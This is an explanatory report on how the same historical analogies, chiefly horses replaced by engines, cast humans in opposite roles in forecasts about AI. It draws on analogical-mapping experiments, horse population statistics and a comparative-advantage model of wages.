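# Who is displaced when the same historical analogy about AI fits both sides

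## What it means to reverse the roles in a historical analogy

A historical analogy is an argument that draws a conclusion about one situation from a similar episode in the past. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often use such analogies because the change they want to forecast has no direct precedent. Four episodes recur in their work: the replacement of horses by engines, the colonization of other peoples' land, the domestication of animals, and the industrial revolution. In each, one party lost out to another or came under its control, so each seems to offer a lesson about who will displace whom as AI improves. Yet writers who agree on the history often draw opposite lessons because they cast humans in opposite roles.

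The history of the horse has been used to tell both kinds of story. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) describes the response to an earlier essay, which had argued that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever a person can) would not make human labour worthless. One of the most common replies was to ask why people should fare better than horses, whose population collapsed after engines put them out of work. In this version of the analogy, which this report calls humans-as-horses, people take the role of the horses and AI takes the role of the engine.

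Jarrahi and Ahalt (2024) compare AI to a horse and humans to its riders in *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions*. Horses carried people for thousands of years without making riders unnecessary. They think a well-designed AI system can likewise complement its users under their direction instead of imitating and replacing them. This report refers to this version of the analogy as AI-as-horse.

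### The form of the argument

The source case is the historical episode an argument draws on, and the target case is the situation the argument is about, here humans and AI. A role assignment pairs each party in the source case with a party in the target case. Role reversal keeps the same source case but swaps which party is paired with humans and which with AI.

Psychologists call the pairing a mapping. According to Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), people line up the relations that two cases share, then pair objects one to one by the role each plays in those relations, whether or not the objects look alike. A typist can therefore take a carthorse's place in an argument because both work for someone who could replace them with a machine.

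The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the standard form of an argument from analogy, with S for the source case and T for the target case:

1. S resembles T in certain known respects.
2. S has a further feature, Q.
3. Therefore T also has Q, or something like it.

The conclusion may be false even when both premises are true. The form is also far too easy to satisfy. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, lists some arguments that fit it perfectly but reached false conclusions: the dark depressions on the Moon look like seas, so they should hold water; whales resemble fish, so they should have gills. The form doesn't specify which resemblances bear on the conclusion.

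The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a fuller layout in 1966, a table that places the two cases side by side with corresponding features on the same row. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces her simplest example, a table for considering whether there are humans on the Moon.

| Earth | Moon |
|---|---|
| spherical | spherical |
| atmosphere | no atmosphere |
| humans | ? |

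Hesse read this table in two directions. Horizontal relations run across a row and show similarities or differences between the cases. Vertical relations run down a column and connect features within one case, usually as cause and effect. The Earth and the Moon are both round, but roundness doesn't keep people alive, whereas air does. The difference in atmosphere is therefore enough to defeat the argument, even if the two matched in a dozen more features of shape, motion and sunlight.

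A causal condition is a fact about the source case that helped bring about its outcome, as air does for human life on Earth. A disanalogy is a difference between the two cases, and it matters when it removes or changes a causal condition. On Norton's reconstruction, Hesse similarly holds that an argument from analogy is strong if the shared features help cause the further feature being inferred, and weak if the differences tend to prevent it. How much belief even a strong argument can justify is a separate and harder question.

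The names for the rows come partly from the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) calls the features that two objects share their positive analogy and the features that only one of them has their negative analogy. The chapter that sets out these terms defines only those two, though philosophers often credit Keynes with a third, the neutral analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* credits the threefold distinction to Hesse and illustrates it with the old picture of a gas as a swarm of billiard balls. Molecules and billiard balls both have mass (positive), only billiard balls have colours (negative), and a physicist would have to find out whether the two present the same cross-section when they collide (neutral). The question mark in the Moon's column is also a neutral entry.

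Keynes also distinguished the known analogy, which covers the likenesses and differences established so far, from the total analogy, which covers those that complete knowledge would reveal. The distinction matters for AI because historians can supply most of the relevant facts about horses, while many of the facts about AI are still unknown or likely to change.

### The horse table, filled in twice

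Here is Hesse's table for humans-as-horses, with a third column that marks the kind of each row.

| Source case: horses and engines | Target case: humans and AI | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Horses hauled, carried and ploughed for their owners | People work for employers | positive |
| Owners paid for feed and stabling because the work was worth it | Employers pay wages because the work is worth it | positive |
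| Engines took over one task after another | AI systems take over one task after another | positive |
| Owners decided how many foals to breed | Parents decide how many children to have | negative |
| No horse could own an engine | People can own AI systems, or shares in them | negative |
| Engines came to do most horse work for less than the cost of keeping a horse | Will AI do most human work for less than the cost of keeping a person? | neutral |
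| Horses lost most of their work, and their numbers collapsed | People lose most of their work, and perhaps their numbers | inferred |

The table for AI-as-horse takes its likenesses from Jarrahi and Ahalt. The differences and the open question are easy enough to add.

| Source case: horses and riders | Target case: AI and its users | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Horses have powers that riders lack | AI systems analyse more data than people can | positive |
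| Trainers tame a wild horse before they rely on it | Developers curb a system's harmful behaviour before people rely on it | positive |
| Even a trained horse may shy or bolt | Even a trained system may behave in ways nobody foresaw | positive |
| Reins carry the rider's authority | Guardrails and human oversight carry the user's authority | positive |
| Horses cannot devise and revise a long plan | AI agents can work through many steps towards a goal | negative |
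| Horses never learned to do the rider's part | Will AI leave the rider's part to people? | neutral |
| Riders stayed in charge, and horses did not replace them | People stay in charge, and AI does not replace them | inferred |

The positive rows in both tables are true or nearly true, and neither table contains a mistake about horses. The tables differ in their bottom rows, where people lose most of their work in one and keep their place in the other. Counting matches cannot settle which table is right, because anyone could easily add five more to either.

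The two tables depend on different vertical relations, which are claims about what caused the outcome. In humans-as-horses, the collapse was caused by a substitute that cost less than the horse's upkeep, meaning what it takes to keep a worker, human or animal, alive and able to work. In AI-as-horse, the rider's authority rested on a difference in ability. Jarrahi and Ahalt describe horses as flight animals with a limited capacity for interpretation, while humans can make plans, carry them out and change them. The neutral row in each table shows where someone would have to examine AI itself. The negative row is more awkward in the AI-as-horse table. If the rider stayed in charge because only the rider could plan, then an AI that plans differs from the horse in the very respect on which the analogy depends.

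The two analogies conflict partly because they cover different periods. The story of horses and riders ends before the engine arrives, and the story of horses and engines begins there. Both could come true in turn, with AI serving people for some years as horses served riders, then replacing them as engines replaced horses. The engine story also includes the people who owned the horses and later bought the engines. Someone who accepts every fact in the humans-as-horses table can still cast humans as the owners, which changes the forecast from ruin to wealth.

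Humans are unusually easy to move between roles in this way because they appear in both the source case and the target case. The same is true of the Thebans in Aristotle's example of an argument from a similar case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He argues that Athens would do wrong to fight its neighbour Thebes, since the Thebans' war on their own neighbours, the Phocians, had been an evil to the Thebans. The Thebans are the attackers in the source case and the attacked in the target case. Nobody finds this confusing, because the relation Aristotle cares about, war between neighbours, determines each side's role. Writers on AI have not agreed on the relation, so someone who pairs humans with humans compares people today to the riders and owners of horses, while someone who looks for whoever does the work that a machine could do compares them to the horses.

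### Who might be the displaced party

"Humans" in the tables above is a convenient but ambiguous term, because writers have at least three different parties in mind as the one that loses.

The replies that Tabarrok reports concern human labour in general, so the candidate for displacement is humanity as a whole. Some writers go well beyond labour. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, sets out the view, which Shapiro once held and now rejects, that people are a stepping stone to machine life. One argument for it, from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, is that humans can learn but are largely stuck with their bodies, while a machine could redesign its hardware as well as its software. Another comes from Dan Faggella, who, by Shapiro's account, believes that humans have a duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. On that view displacement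 is the goal, so it would be good news if the analogy with the horse held.

AI systems are the second candidate, and people commonly cast them as the working animal. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in July 2023 that regulation should keep AI "from turning into a runaway wild horse", as recorded in AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). Ruby (2026), in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, groups AI with things people shaped to their needs, rather than with machines such as cars, which engineers assemble from parts they understand. Programmers also use the image in their jargon, calling the software around an AI model a harness. An explainer from Technically compares the model to a wild horse and this software to a harness with reins. The comparison is imperfect because the software also supplies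 the loop that lets the model take many steps, and a horse's harness does nothing similar.

All of these put AI in a subordinate place, but they don't show that AI has lost anything. A wild horse had a life of its own before anyone caught it, but a model had no earlier work, land or freedom for its developers to take away. The difference between subordination and loss is clearest in a remark by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who called the automated machine "the economic equivalent of slave labour". The machine has the slave's role there, but Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener*, reads the line as a warning about human workers, who lose their jobs.

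The remaining case is the displacement of some humans by others. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow's summary of what AI companies promise their investors: your boss will fire you, replace you with an AI, keep half your salary and give the other half to the AI company. AI is a tool in this story and has no side. In the horse table, the employee is the horse, AI is the engine, and the boss and the AI company share the owner's role. The pairing is still one to one because "humans" is now two entries.

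When humanity is divided this way, "humans are the horses" and "humans are the owners" can both be true of different people, and much of the dispute is about who owns what. That holds only as long as the owners' role is safe. People who think AI could displace humanity as a whole expect it to take over decisions and ownership too, which would displace the owners along with everyone else.

### What the displaced party loses

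The word "displaced" also changes its meaning from one precedent to the next.

| Source case | Displaced party | What it lost | The same loss for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and engines | horses | work and numbers | few paid jobs and a shrinking population |
| Colonization | colonized peoples | land and self-rule | resources and government in the hands of AI systems or their owners |
| Domestication | domesticated animals | control of their breeding, often while growing in number | a large population whose way of life others decide |
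| The industrial revolution | hand weavers | wages | people still at work, for less money |

A group can suffer one of these losses without the others. Sheep are plentiful but have no say in which of them breed. A colonized people might work harder than before, on land that used to be theirs. A hand weaver whose earnings had fallen by half could still marry, move away or take up another trade. A forecaster who predicts that AI will displace humans has therefore said very little until they specify the loss, since employment figures, population counts, property records and election results would each test a different version of the prediction.

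Arguments go wrong when the meaning of "displaced" shifts between premise and conclusion. A writer may begin with AI taking people's jobs and end with the horse's fate, a collapse in numbers. Horse numbers collapsed because owners bred horses for work and stopped when the work ran out. Nobody breeds people for employers, so the claim that losing jobs would reduce the human population needs a separate argument. A shift in the other direction, starting from population numbers, gives false comfort. The enormous number of chickens alive today is poor evidence that chickens benefited from domestication, and a growing human population would be equally poor evidence that people had kept control of AI.

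## Why people can assign the roles either way

Two writers can agree on everything that happened to horses, use "displaced" in the same sense, and still disagree about who the horse represents. Psychologists know a fair amount about how people make that choice, and some of their best evidence comes from the Gulf War. When the United States attacked Iraq in January 1991, supporters of the attack compared Saddam Hussein, whose army had seized Kuwait, to Hitler. The comparison left open which country the United States corresponded to. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) asked students to match the other people and countries to their World War II counterparts.

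### Who is George Bush?

On 17 and 18 January, 122 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, attempted the task. They had to suppose that someone had compared Saddam to Hitler and, whether or not they agreed, write down the most natural match from the Second World War for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President George Bush.

If Saddam is Hitler, then Iraq is Germany, and Kuwait is one of the countries that Germany took over. America's part is harder to fill. The America of 1991 resembles the America of the 1940s because it is the same country and because it again supplied most of the arms. It also resembles Britain, which opposed Hitler early, while America stayed out of the war until Japan bombed it. Spellman and Holyoak analysed 42 sets of answers:

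| | America matches America | America matches Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bush matches Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush matches Churchill | 6 | 13 |

Thirty-four of the 42 students kept the leader with his own country. If they had chosen the leader and the country separately, in the same overall proportions, about 22 would have done so. Their match for America also affected their match for Saudi Arabia. Among students who matched America with itself, 8 of the 16 who found a match for Saudi Arabia gave it Britain's part, which was still free. None of the seven who had already given Britain's part to America also gave it to Saudi Arabia, and most of them chose France instead.

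The researchers left the other 80 students out of the count. Forty-one gave no match for Bush or for America, and nearly all of them had left Bush blank. Others failed to match Iraq with Germany or found no match for Kuwait, and seven picked some other leader or country, or a group such as the Allies. Because the table excluded any third reading, the two-way split looks tidier than it was among all the students. The exclusions don't explain why students paired Roosevelt with America and Churchill with Britain, because the researchers kept the mixed answers too.

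Casting AI as the engine also leaves open which role humans play, and that choice affects who fills the other roles. If people are the horses, the owners might be employers, AI companies, or AI systems that have taken charge. If people are the owners, the horses must be something else, such as older software, or have no counterpart.

Both of the students' readings put America on the defending side, so neither swapped the aggressor and the defender. That more drastic reversal came up over the next war with Iraq. In *Connecting the Dots*, Conolly Smith considers comparisons between the 2003 invasion and the 1930s, and finds it inaccurate to liken either Saddam Hussein or George W. Bush to Hitler. People could compare Saddam to Hitler because he was a dictator, or Bush to Hitler because they saw him as determined to force a war, as Conolly Smith does.

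### Four accurate histories

In February and March 1991, Spellman and Holyoak gave 76 students the same task, but first had each of them read one of four short histories of the Second World War. The researchers took all the facts from two history books and opened every version with the same account of Hitler's conquests, then varied the emphasis. One version focused on Churchill's leadership and pointed out that America had stayed out of the war until Pearl Harbor. Another focused on Roosevelt's efforts to arm the Allies and on how much America supplied. In the other two, the researchers tried to separate each leader from his country. One version gave the most prominence to Churchill and America, and the other to Roosevelt and Britain.

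When a history emphasized a leader and his own country, most readers matched Bush and America with that pair. Eleven readers of the Churchill-and-Britain history chose Churchill and Britain, while two chose Roosevelt and America. Among readers of the Roosevelt-and-America history, 11 chose Roosevelt and America and one chose Churchill and Britain. The histories designed to break up these pairs mostly failed. After reading that Churchill was the main leader and America the main country, 11 students still matched America with Britain, apparently because they had already matched Bush with Churchill and chose Churchill's country to fit.

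Of the 50 students in the analysis, 44 (88%) matched Bush and America with a leader and that leader's own country. The analysis excluded another 26 students who gave no suitable match for Bush or America, or gave more than one, so the 88% applies only to students who gave a single answer.

The four histories contained no false statements, yet they led readers to assign the roles differently. A history of the horse could easily do the same. Readers will tend to compare themselves to the horse if the history focuses on the cost of feed, and to the farmer if it focuses on his buying a tractor. Both versions would pass a fact-check, and a check for contradictions would find none, since each role assignment is consistent with itself.

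### How the pairing works

The idea that people pair objects by their roles is central to structure-mapping theory, which Dedre Gentner proposed in the early 1980s. According to the theory, people also prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially one linked by cause and effect. Gentner calls this preference systematicity.

Gentner (1987), in *Mechanisms of Analogical Learning*, shows the theory at work in a computer program that compares flowing water with flowing heat. In one case water runs through a pipe from a beaker to a vial, and in the other heat passes along a metal bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. The program proceeds in three steps:

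1. It lists every local match, however trivial, including the fact that water and coffee are both liquids.
2. It combines the matches that fit together into larger sets, in which each object has a single counterpart.
3. It scores the sets, and favours those with deep chains of connected relations.

The winning set pairs pressure with temperature, because a difference in pressure causes the water to flow. The researchers' description of heat contains a temperature difference and a flow but no causal link between them. The program copies that link from the description of water.

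That copying makes an analogy both useful and risky. The copied link happens to be true in the heat analogy. The horse analogy takes the causal claim that a cheaper substitute ruined whoever did the work before, and adds it to a description of AI that did not contain it. Gentner treats such additions as candidate claims that someone must still check against the facts of the target case.

Systematicity also leaves some pairings open. Gentner's *Analogical Reasoning, Psychology of* gives the example of "Lassie rescued Timmy" and "Timmy rescued Fluffy". Timmy in the first sentence could match Timmy in the second, because he is the same boy, or Fluffy, because both are rescued. People seem to consider both possibilities before settling on one. Humans appear in both cases of an analogy about AI, so they too can be matched by identity or by role.

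Even a very young child can match people by their roles rather than by who they are. Holyoak and Thagard's *The Analogical Mind* (1997) describes Aaron, a two-year-old whose mother used to kiss his bruises better. One morning she hurt her own hand, and he offered to kiss it. He gave her his old role, as the injured one, and took hers. If he had matched his mother with herself, he would have told her to kiss her own hand.

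Holyoak and Thagard explain such choices by three pressures, any of which the others can override. The first is structure. People tend to give each party one counterpart and keep relations intact, so if Iraq's attack on Kuwait matches Germany's attack on Poland, Iraq has to match Germany and Kuwait has to match Poland. The second is similarity of meaning, so people match "invade" with "occupy" more readily than with "president of". The third is purpose. People tend to choose pairings that bear on what they want from the analogy, or that they have accepted in advance, as the students accepted that Saddam was Hitler.

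Their computer model, ACME, represents every possible pairing as a unit with a level of activation, which measures how strongly the model currently favours it. Pairings that fit together, such as Iraq with Germany and Kuwait with Poland, raise each other's activation. Pairings that compete, such as Kuwait with Poland and Kuwait with Austria, lower it. With the settings that Spellman and Holyoak used, each unit changes at every step according to this rule:

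new *a* = *a*(1 − *d*) + *E*(1 − *a*) + *I*(*a* + 0.3)

Here *a* is the unit's current activation and *d* is a small rate of decay. *E* is the total support from units that fit with the unit, and *I*, which is zero or negative, is the total opposition from its competitors. Support pushes the activation towards a ceiling of 1, and opposition pushes it towards a floor of −0.3. For the two wars, the network had more than 4,000 units and settled after 323 to 397 rounds of updating.

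The model produced much the same answers as the students. The main exception was the history that made Churchill the main leader and America the main country, for which the model split America's match between America and Britain, while most students chose Britain. The researchers had to translate the histories into logical notation themselves, and they admit that some of their choices were arbitrary. The simulation is therefore good evidence that these pressures could produce the students' answers, but weaker evidence that they did.

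Spellman and Holyoak compare the result to the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube in which either of two faces can appear to be in front. All four corners of a face come forward together, so viewers see one version of the cube or the other, never a mixture. The two readings of the Gulf War behaved similarly. When Bush's match changed from Roosevelt to Churchill, America's usually changed too, and Saudi Arabia's often did. In ACME, a small early advantage for one reading can tip the whole network into it. The rule above measures how well the pairings fit one another, not whether the resulting forecast is true.

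People can match a country and its leader with counterparts from different pairs if the facts favor doing so strongly enough. In a third experiment, Spellman and Holyoak invented a prosperous country with a kind president, and asked students to match the country and the president with countries and rulers on another planet, where one country was rich and the other poor. When the rich country had a kind king, all 24 students in the analysis matched the prosperous country with the rich one and the president with the king. When the king ruled the poor country and a dictator ruled the rich one, 9 of 22 students (41%) matched the president with the king but his country with the dictator's.

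### When only the purpose changes

The histories changed what people knew about the source case, whereas Spellman and Holyoak (1996), in *Pragmatics in Analogical Mapping*, kept the facts fixed and changed what people wanted to find out. They reused their invented planets and told students about Captain Krick, who had to advise a federation on its dealings with three countries. Anthar was large, prosperous and humanely governed. Grandus was also large and rich, but an evil emperor ruled it. Minutus was small and poor, with a benevolent king. Anthar therefore resembled Grandus in size and wealth, and Minutus in how it was governed.

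One group judged which countries would make good trading partners. Another judged which deserved membership of the federation, based mainly on openness to foreign ideas and respect for all forms of life. A control group judged both. Everyone then wrote down Anthar's match on the other planet.

| Purpose | Anthar matches rich Grandus | Anthar matches humane Minutus | None or other |
|---|---|---|---|
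| Trade (37 students) | 54% | 19% | 27% |
| Membership (33 students) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Both (34 students) | 50% | 35% | 15% |

The preference reversed even though the countries were the same. The researchers excluded only 12 of the 116 students, far fewer than in the Gulf War survey. A more serious worry is that students rated each country for trade or membership, and justified the rating, shortly before they did the matching. Someone who had just rated Anthar and Minutus as good candidates for membership might have matched them just to be consistent.

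The effect was less even in a second experiment, again with invented countries. Barebrute had a strong army and a weak economy, so it resembled both Millpower, a military power, and Hungerall, which lived on economic aid. Students who had to think about military matters preferred Millpower by 65% to 29%. Those who had to think about economics preferred Hungerall, but only by 43% to 35%. The question's layout also mattered, since 8 of the 16 control students chose Barebrute twice when the researchers listed Millpower and Hungerall separately and asked for the match of each. Many people similarly resemble both sides of an analogy about AI. An employee whose pension fund holds shares in AI companies could lose a salary, like the horse, and gain from the machine, like the owner.

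People who write about AI also use the horse analogy for different purposes. A trade union wants to know what will happen to wages, so it has reason to look for whoever did the work. An investor wants to know who will collect the profits, and has reason to look for whoever owned the horses and bought the engines. Each could honestly report that the analogy supports their case, and each would have chosen the counterpart that answers their own question. The experiments don't show this, since their participants were students with nothing at stake, matching imaginary countries. The experiments measured how people assigned the roles, and no fact about the planets could have made either answer correct.

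### Before, during or after the match

Gentner accepts that people's goals affect how they use analogies but disagrees about the stage at which this happens. In the 1987 account, goals shape the description that goes into the matching process and help the person judge afterwards whether the result is useful. The matching itself depends only on structure.

Gentner gives several reasons to think that goals don't control how people match the two sides of an analogy. Goals influence all kinds of thinking, so they can't be what is distinctive about analogy. People can also understand an analogy in isolation, with no problem to solve. And analogies sometimes lead people to things they weren't looking for. The mathematician Henri Poincaré set out to prove a theorem and instead discovered a class of functions that proved it wrong. Gentner argues that he would have had trouble finding them if his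 goal had controlled the matching.

Spellman and Holyoak concede that Gentner's account could explain some of their results. The students judging trade might have thought up extra facts about trade as they read, changing the description before they began matching. Or they might have found both matches equally good and reported the one that suited the task.

In their third experiment, designed to rule out these explanations, 128 students received the plots of two soap operas and were asked to help prove that the writers of one had copied the other. In the first show, Peter is Mary's boss and is in love with her. In the second, Nancy is John's boss, but John is in love with her. Peter therefore matches Nancy as the boss and John as the one in love, so the same couple can fill the two parts in either order. Of the three experiments, this is the closest to the dispute over horses. A second couple,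 David and Lisa, have the same arrangement, and a subplot about stolen inheritances makes one couple a slightly better fit than the other.

The students read both plots, then learned whether they had to predict an episode about work or one about romance, and then matched the characters. Among the 88 students whose answers the researchers could analyse, 72% matched Peter and Mary by the relation that mattered for their task. The inheritance subplot was irrelevant to that task, yet 65% of the 88 chose a match that agreed with it. If the students' purpose had screened out irrelevant facts before matching, the subplot should have had no influence. Spellman and Holyoak conclude that purpose reduces the weight of such facts during matching but doesn't remove them.

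That is good evidence against a complete filter but weaker evidence against Gentner's view as a whole, because Spellman and Holyoak allow that some combination of earlier and later steps could account for any pattern of answers. Gentner cites their study in her encyclopedia article as evidence that people choose the mapping relevant to their goals, but she does not say when the goals take effect.

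Whether purpose affects matching itself matters to a forecaster who wants to guard against a convenient choice of roles. If purpose affects only the steps before and after matching, writing out all the relevant facts and every workable assignment should remove much of its influence. If it also affects matching, a forecaster with the full list will still lean towards the assignment that suits their question. The students in the soap-opera experiment could look back at both plots while they answered, and most of them still followed the purpose.

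Gentner's article also says that once people have a match, they ask whether it is structurally sound, whether its conclusions are factually correct, and whether those conclusions are relevant to the goal. Where little is known or people dispute the facts, as in politics, Gentner thinks relevance may matter more to them than correctness. Forecasts about AI often involve both little knowledge and disputed facts. Both horse analogies in Hesse's table above are structurally sound, and each is relevant to somebody's goal, so the only way to choose between them is to ask whether their conclusions are correct.

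### Tests on language models

The finding that people aim for consistent matches has held up well. Gentner cites further experiments that support it, including work by Krawczyk and colleagues from 2004, and reports general agreement that people match by role. Researchers disagree more about whether language models do the same. According to Gentner, Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 did well on a set of analogy problems. Lewis and Mitchell found in 2024 that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse than people on similar problems that were not in the training data. Both models are now several generations old, so those scores are a poor guide to current systems.

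In *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025), researchers took analogies that language models had got wrong and replaced the first pair of terms with a pair from analogies the models had got right. This changed the models' behaviour in at most 38.4% of cases, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that models often fail to carry a relation across even when they start from a good example. When models handled story analogies successfully, their internal representations of the two stories lined up more closely, although the stories shared few words. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026) uses language models to produce abstract descriptions of stories and combines these with structure-mapping of the kind Gentner proposed.

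*Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) asked models which of two stories was more analogous to a source story. It used 18 sets of stories and averaged the results over 100 runs. A model could pass a test like this by recognising that the replacement of horses resembles the arrival of AI, without deciding whether people are the horses or the owners. To find out how models make that decision, researchers would have to copy the 1996 design by giving a model the same facts each time, changing only the purpose in the prompt, and asking it who corresponds to whom.

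## Horses and engines: are humans the horses or their owners?

Whether people are the horses depends on why horses lost their work and whether the same causes apply to people. The economist Wassily Leontief gave the comparison its best-known form. He wrote that people's role as the main input to production "is bound to diminish", just as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming. The sentence comes from his chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces, though some accounts date the comparison to 1966. Leontief had already compared horses with tractors in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979). Fortune (2026) points out that later writers shortened his sentence to "Humans could go the way of horses". The short version could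 as easily mean a collapse in the human population, which Leontief did not predict.

### The case that humans are the horses

Leontief argued that two centuries of machinery had raised wages because engines replaced muscle but still needed people to guide them, so employers needed more and more mental work. In a 1982 article that Conversable Economist (2016) quotes, he described computers taking over that work too, performing "first simple and then increasingly complex mental tasks". He exempted only creative imagination, and thought a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. Such a worker, like the carthorse, had no guarantee of finding another job, in his view.

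Leontief also explained why accepting lower pay would not help for long. A farmer could delay buying a tractor by feeding his horses less oats, but only for a while, because tractors kept improving and horses need a minimum amount of food. Wages have a similar floor, and Leontief thought people would reach it sooner than horses reached theirs. In 1979 he qualified the comparison himself, writing that "human beings are not horses", since they can reason and vote.

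For a long time new work kept turning up for horses, which weakens the obvious reply that people have heard such warnings before and new work has always turned up. When the Liverpool to Manchester railway opened in 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between the two cities, and by 1833 only one did. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because trains brought far more goods and passengers to the stations and horses carried them the rest of the way. Someone who studied the record in 1900 would have found that every machine so far had created more work for horses than it destroyed.

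The petrol engine slowly ended that run. The first petrol tractors were huge and could plough a field but not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 could do both. Even so, the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode report that in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor and no animals. A farmer could reasonably have thought there would always be some jobs for a horse. This history is the best reason to take the comparison seriously, since the long record of human employment looks much like the horse's record before its work ran out.

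### How many horses disappeared, and when

The speed at which the horse population collapsed matters to anyone using the collapse as a forecast. In *Horses*, a five-minute talk posted online in December 2025, the AI researcher Andy Jones says 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Other histories give a fall of about 70% from the peak by 1950.

The published horse counts are enough to choose between them. *You are not a horse*, by the economist Brian Albrecht (2026), gives totals for 1840, 1920 and 1960. DeLong's *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (2026) quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey, who gives a total for 1915. RethinkX's *What do you mean by this time we are the horses?* (2026) also puts the peak in the mid-1910s and the 1960 number at around three million.

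| Year | Number | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million | horses in the United States |
| 1915 | 26.5 million | horses and their relatives on farms |
| 1920 | 27.3 million | horses in the United States |
| 1950 | about 8 million | 70% below the peak |
| 1960 | about 3 million | horses and mules on farms |

The rows don't all count the same animals, but the differences are too small to make Jones's dates right. If three million were left in 1960, after decades of decline, there must have been at least three million in 1950. For those to be a tenth of the 1930 population, the country would have needed at least 30 million in 1930, which is more than it had at its peak. The 70% figure fits the other counts. Jones hopes that people will get "the two decades that horses did", but the number of horses took about 45 years to fall by nearly 90%, from the mid-1910s to 1960.

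Few farm horses and mules died because of the tractor. Olmstead and Rhode found that inspected meat plants slaughtered only 6% of those that disappeared from farms in 1940. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor and didn't replace them.

### Steady progress and sudden replacement

Jones's main point still holds after the correction. Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, argues that a machine can improve at a steady pace for a long time and then overtake its rival quickly. In the talk's second example, chess, computers gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. These figures are not quite consistent, because by the standard formula a swing that large requires a gain of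 about 760 points, which would take 15 years at that rate. But even 15 years is short compared with the centuries in which people were the best players.

The third example is Jones's own job. In 2024 Jones and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. Claude began answering some of them that December. Six months later, Jones was receiving 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month at a thousandth of the cost.

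Economists who doubt the horse forecast usually argue that when something becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, and the extra demand creates work. Here demand grew more than sevenfold, and Claude met all of the growth. This is one employee's account of one part of a job, at a company with strong reason to use its own product. But it shows that demand can grow as these economists expect and still leave no work for the people who did it before.

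### Why there can be work without a living wage

Many economists are optimistic because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Each specializes in the work for which it gives up the least other output. The principle is sound, but people often infer too much from it.

| | Letters drafted in an hour | Accounts checked in an hour |
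|---|---|---|
| AI system | 60 | 20 |
| Person | 2 | 1 |

Suppose that anyone can rent the AI system for $6 an hour.

1. The AI system is better at both tasks. In the time it takes to check one account, it could draft three letters. A person who checks one account gives up only two letters, so the person has the comparative advantage in accounts.
2. If a person checks an account, that frees three minutes of the AI system's time, enough for three more letters. The office therefore gains by hiring the person, provided that the wage is low enough. This is the work that comparative advantage guarantees.
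3. The office could also get the account checked by renting the AI system for three more minutes, which costs 30 cents. It won't pay a person more than 30 cents for the hour.
4. Suppose that food and shelter cost the person $5 for each hour worked. The job exists, and nobody can live on it.

In general, the most a person can earn in an hour at work that AI can also do is

*w* = *r* × the largest value of *a*/*b*

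where *r* is the hourly price of the AI system, *a* is how much of a task a person gets through in an hour, and *b* is how much the AI system does. Comparative advantage tells the person which task has the largest *a*/*b*. It doesn't make the answer larger than the person's upkeep cost.

Horses faced the same limit. A horse could pull a plough as well in 1950 as in 1900, but a tractor could do it for less than the horse cost to keep. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but stabling, vets and the farmer's time did not become cheaper in the same way. AI might lower a much wider range of living costs for people than tractors did for horses, but this would help only if living costs fell faster than *w*.

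The price *r* might also rise. In a June 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that the H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because better models had found more valuable uses for it. Scarce computing power raises the wage at which a person is still worth hiring. But better models also raise *b*, which lowers that wage, so chip rents alone are not much use as a forecast.

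Comparative advantage guarantees people some work only if tasks can be handed over freely between people and AI. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of steps, where AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. They show that a firm may then leave a step to AI even though a person has the comparative advantage in it, because giving that step to the person would break the chain.

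### How close a substitute AI would have to be

Tabarrok accepts that horses had a comparative advantage in something and lost their work anyway. He says this happened because engines were close to a perfect substitute for them. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes when one can replace the other at the same rate in every task, and he says an engine was about 100 times better than a horse at everything a horse did. AI is much better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others, so extra AI makes people more productive by letting each specialise. He adds that workers with and without a college degree are far from perfect substitutes, even though they resemble each other much more than either resembles a computer.

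AI's uneven ability does not by itself keep human wages high. Suppose, using Tabarrok's figures, that an AI system does the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. It is far from a perfect substitute for people, but if it rents for $6 an hour, nobody has to pay an economist more than $3 an hour. People earn well when AI is poor or too expensive at one or more valuable tasks, and there is enough demand for those tasks to employ them. Tabarrok concedes part of this when he says that human wages could fall even while people produce more, if the goods they make become too cheap.

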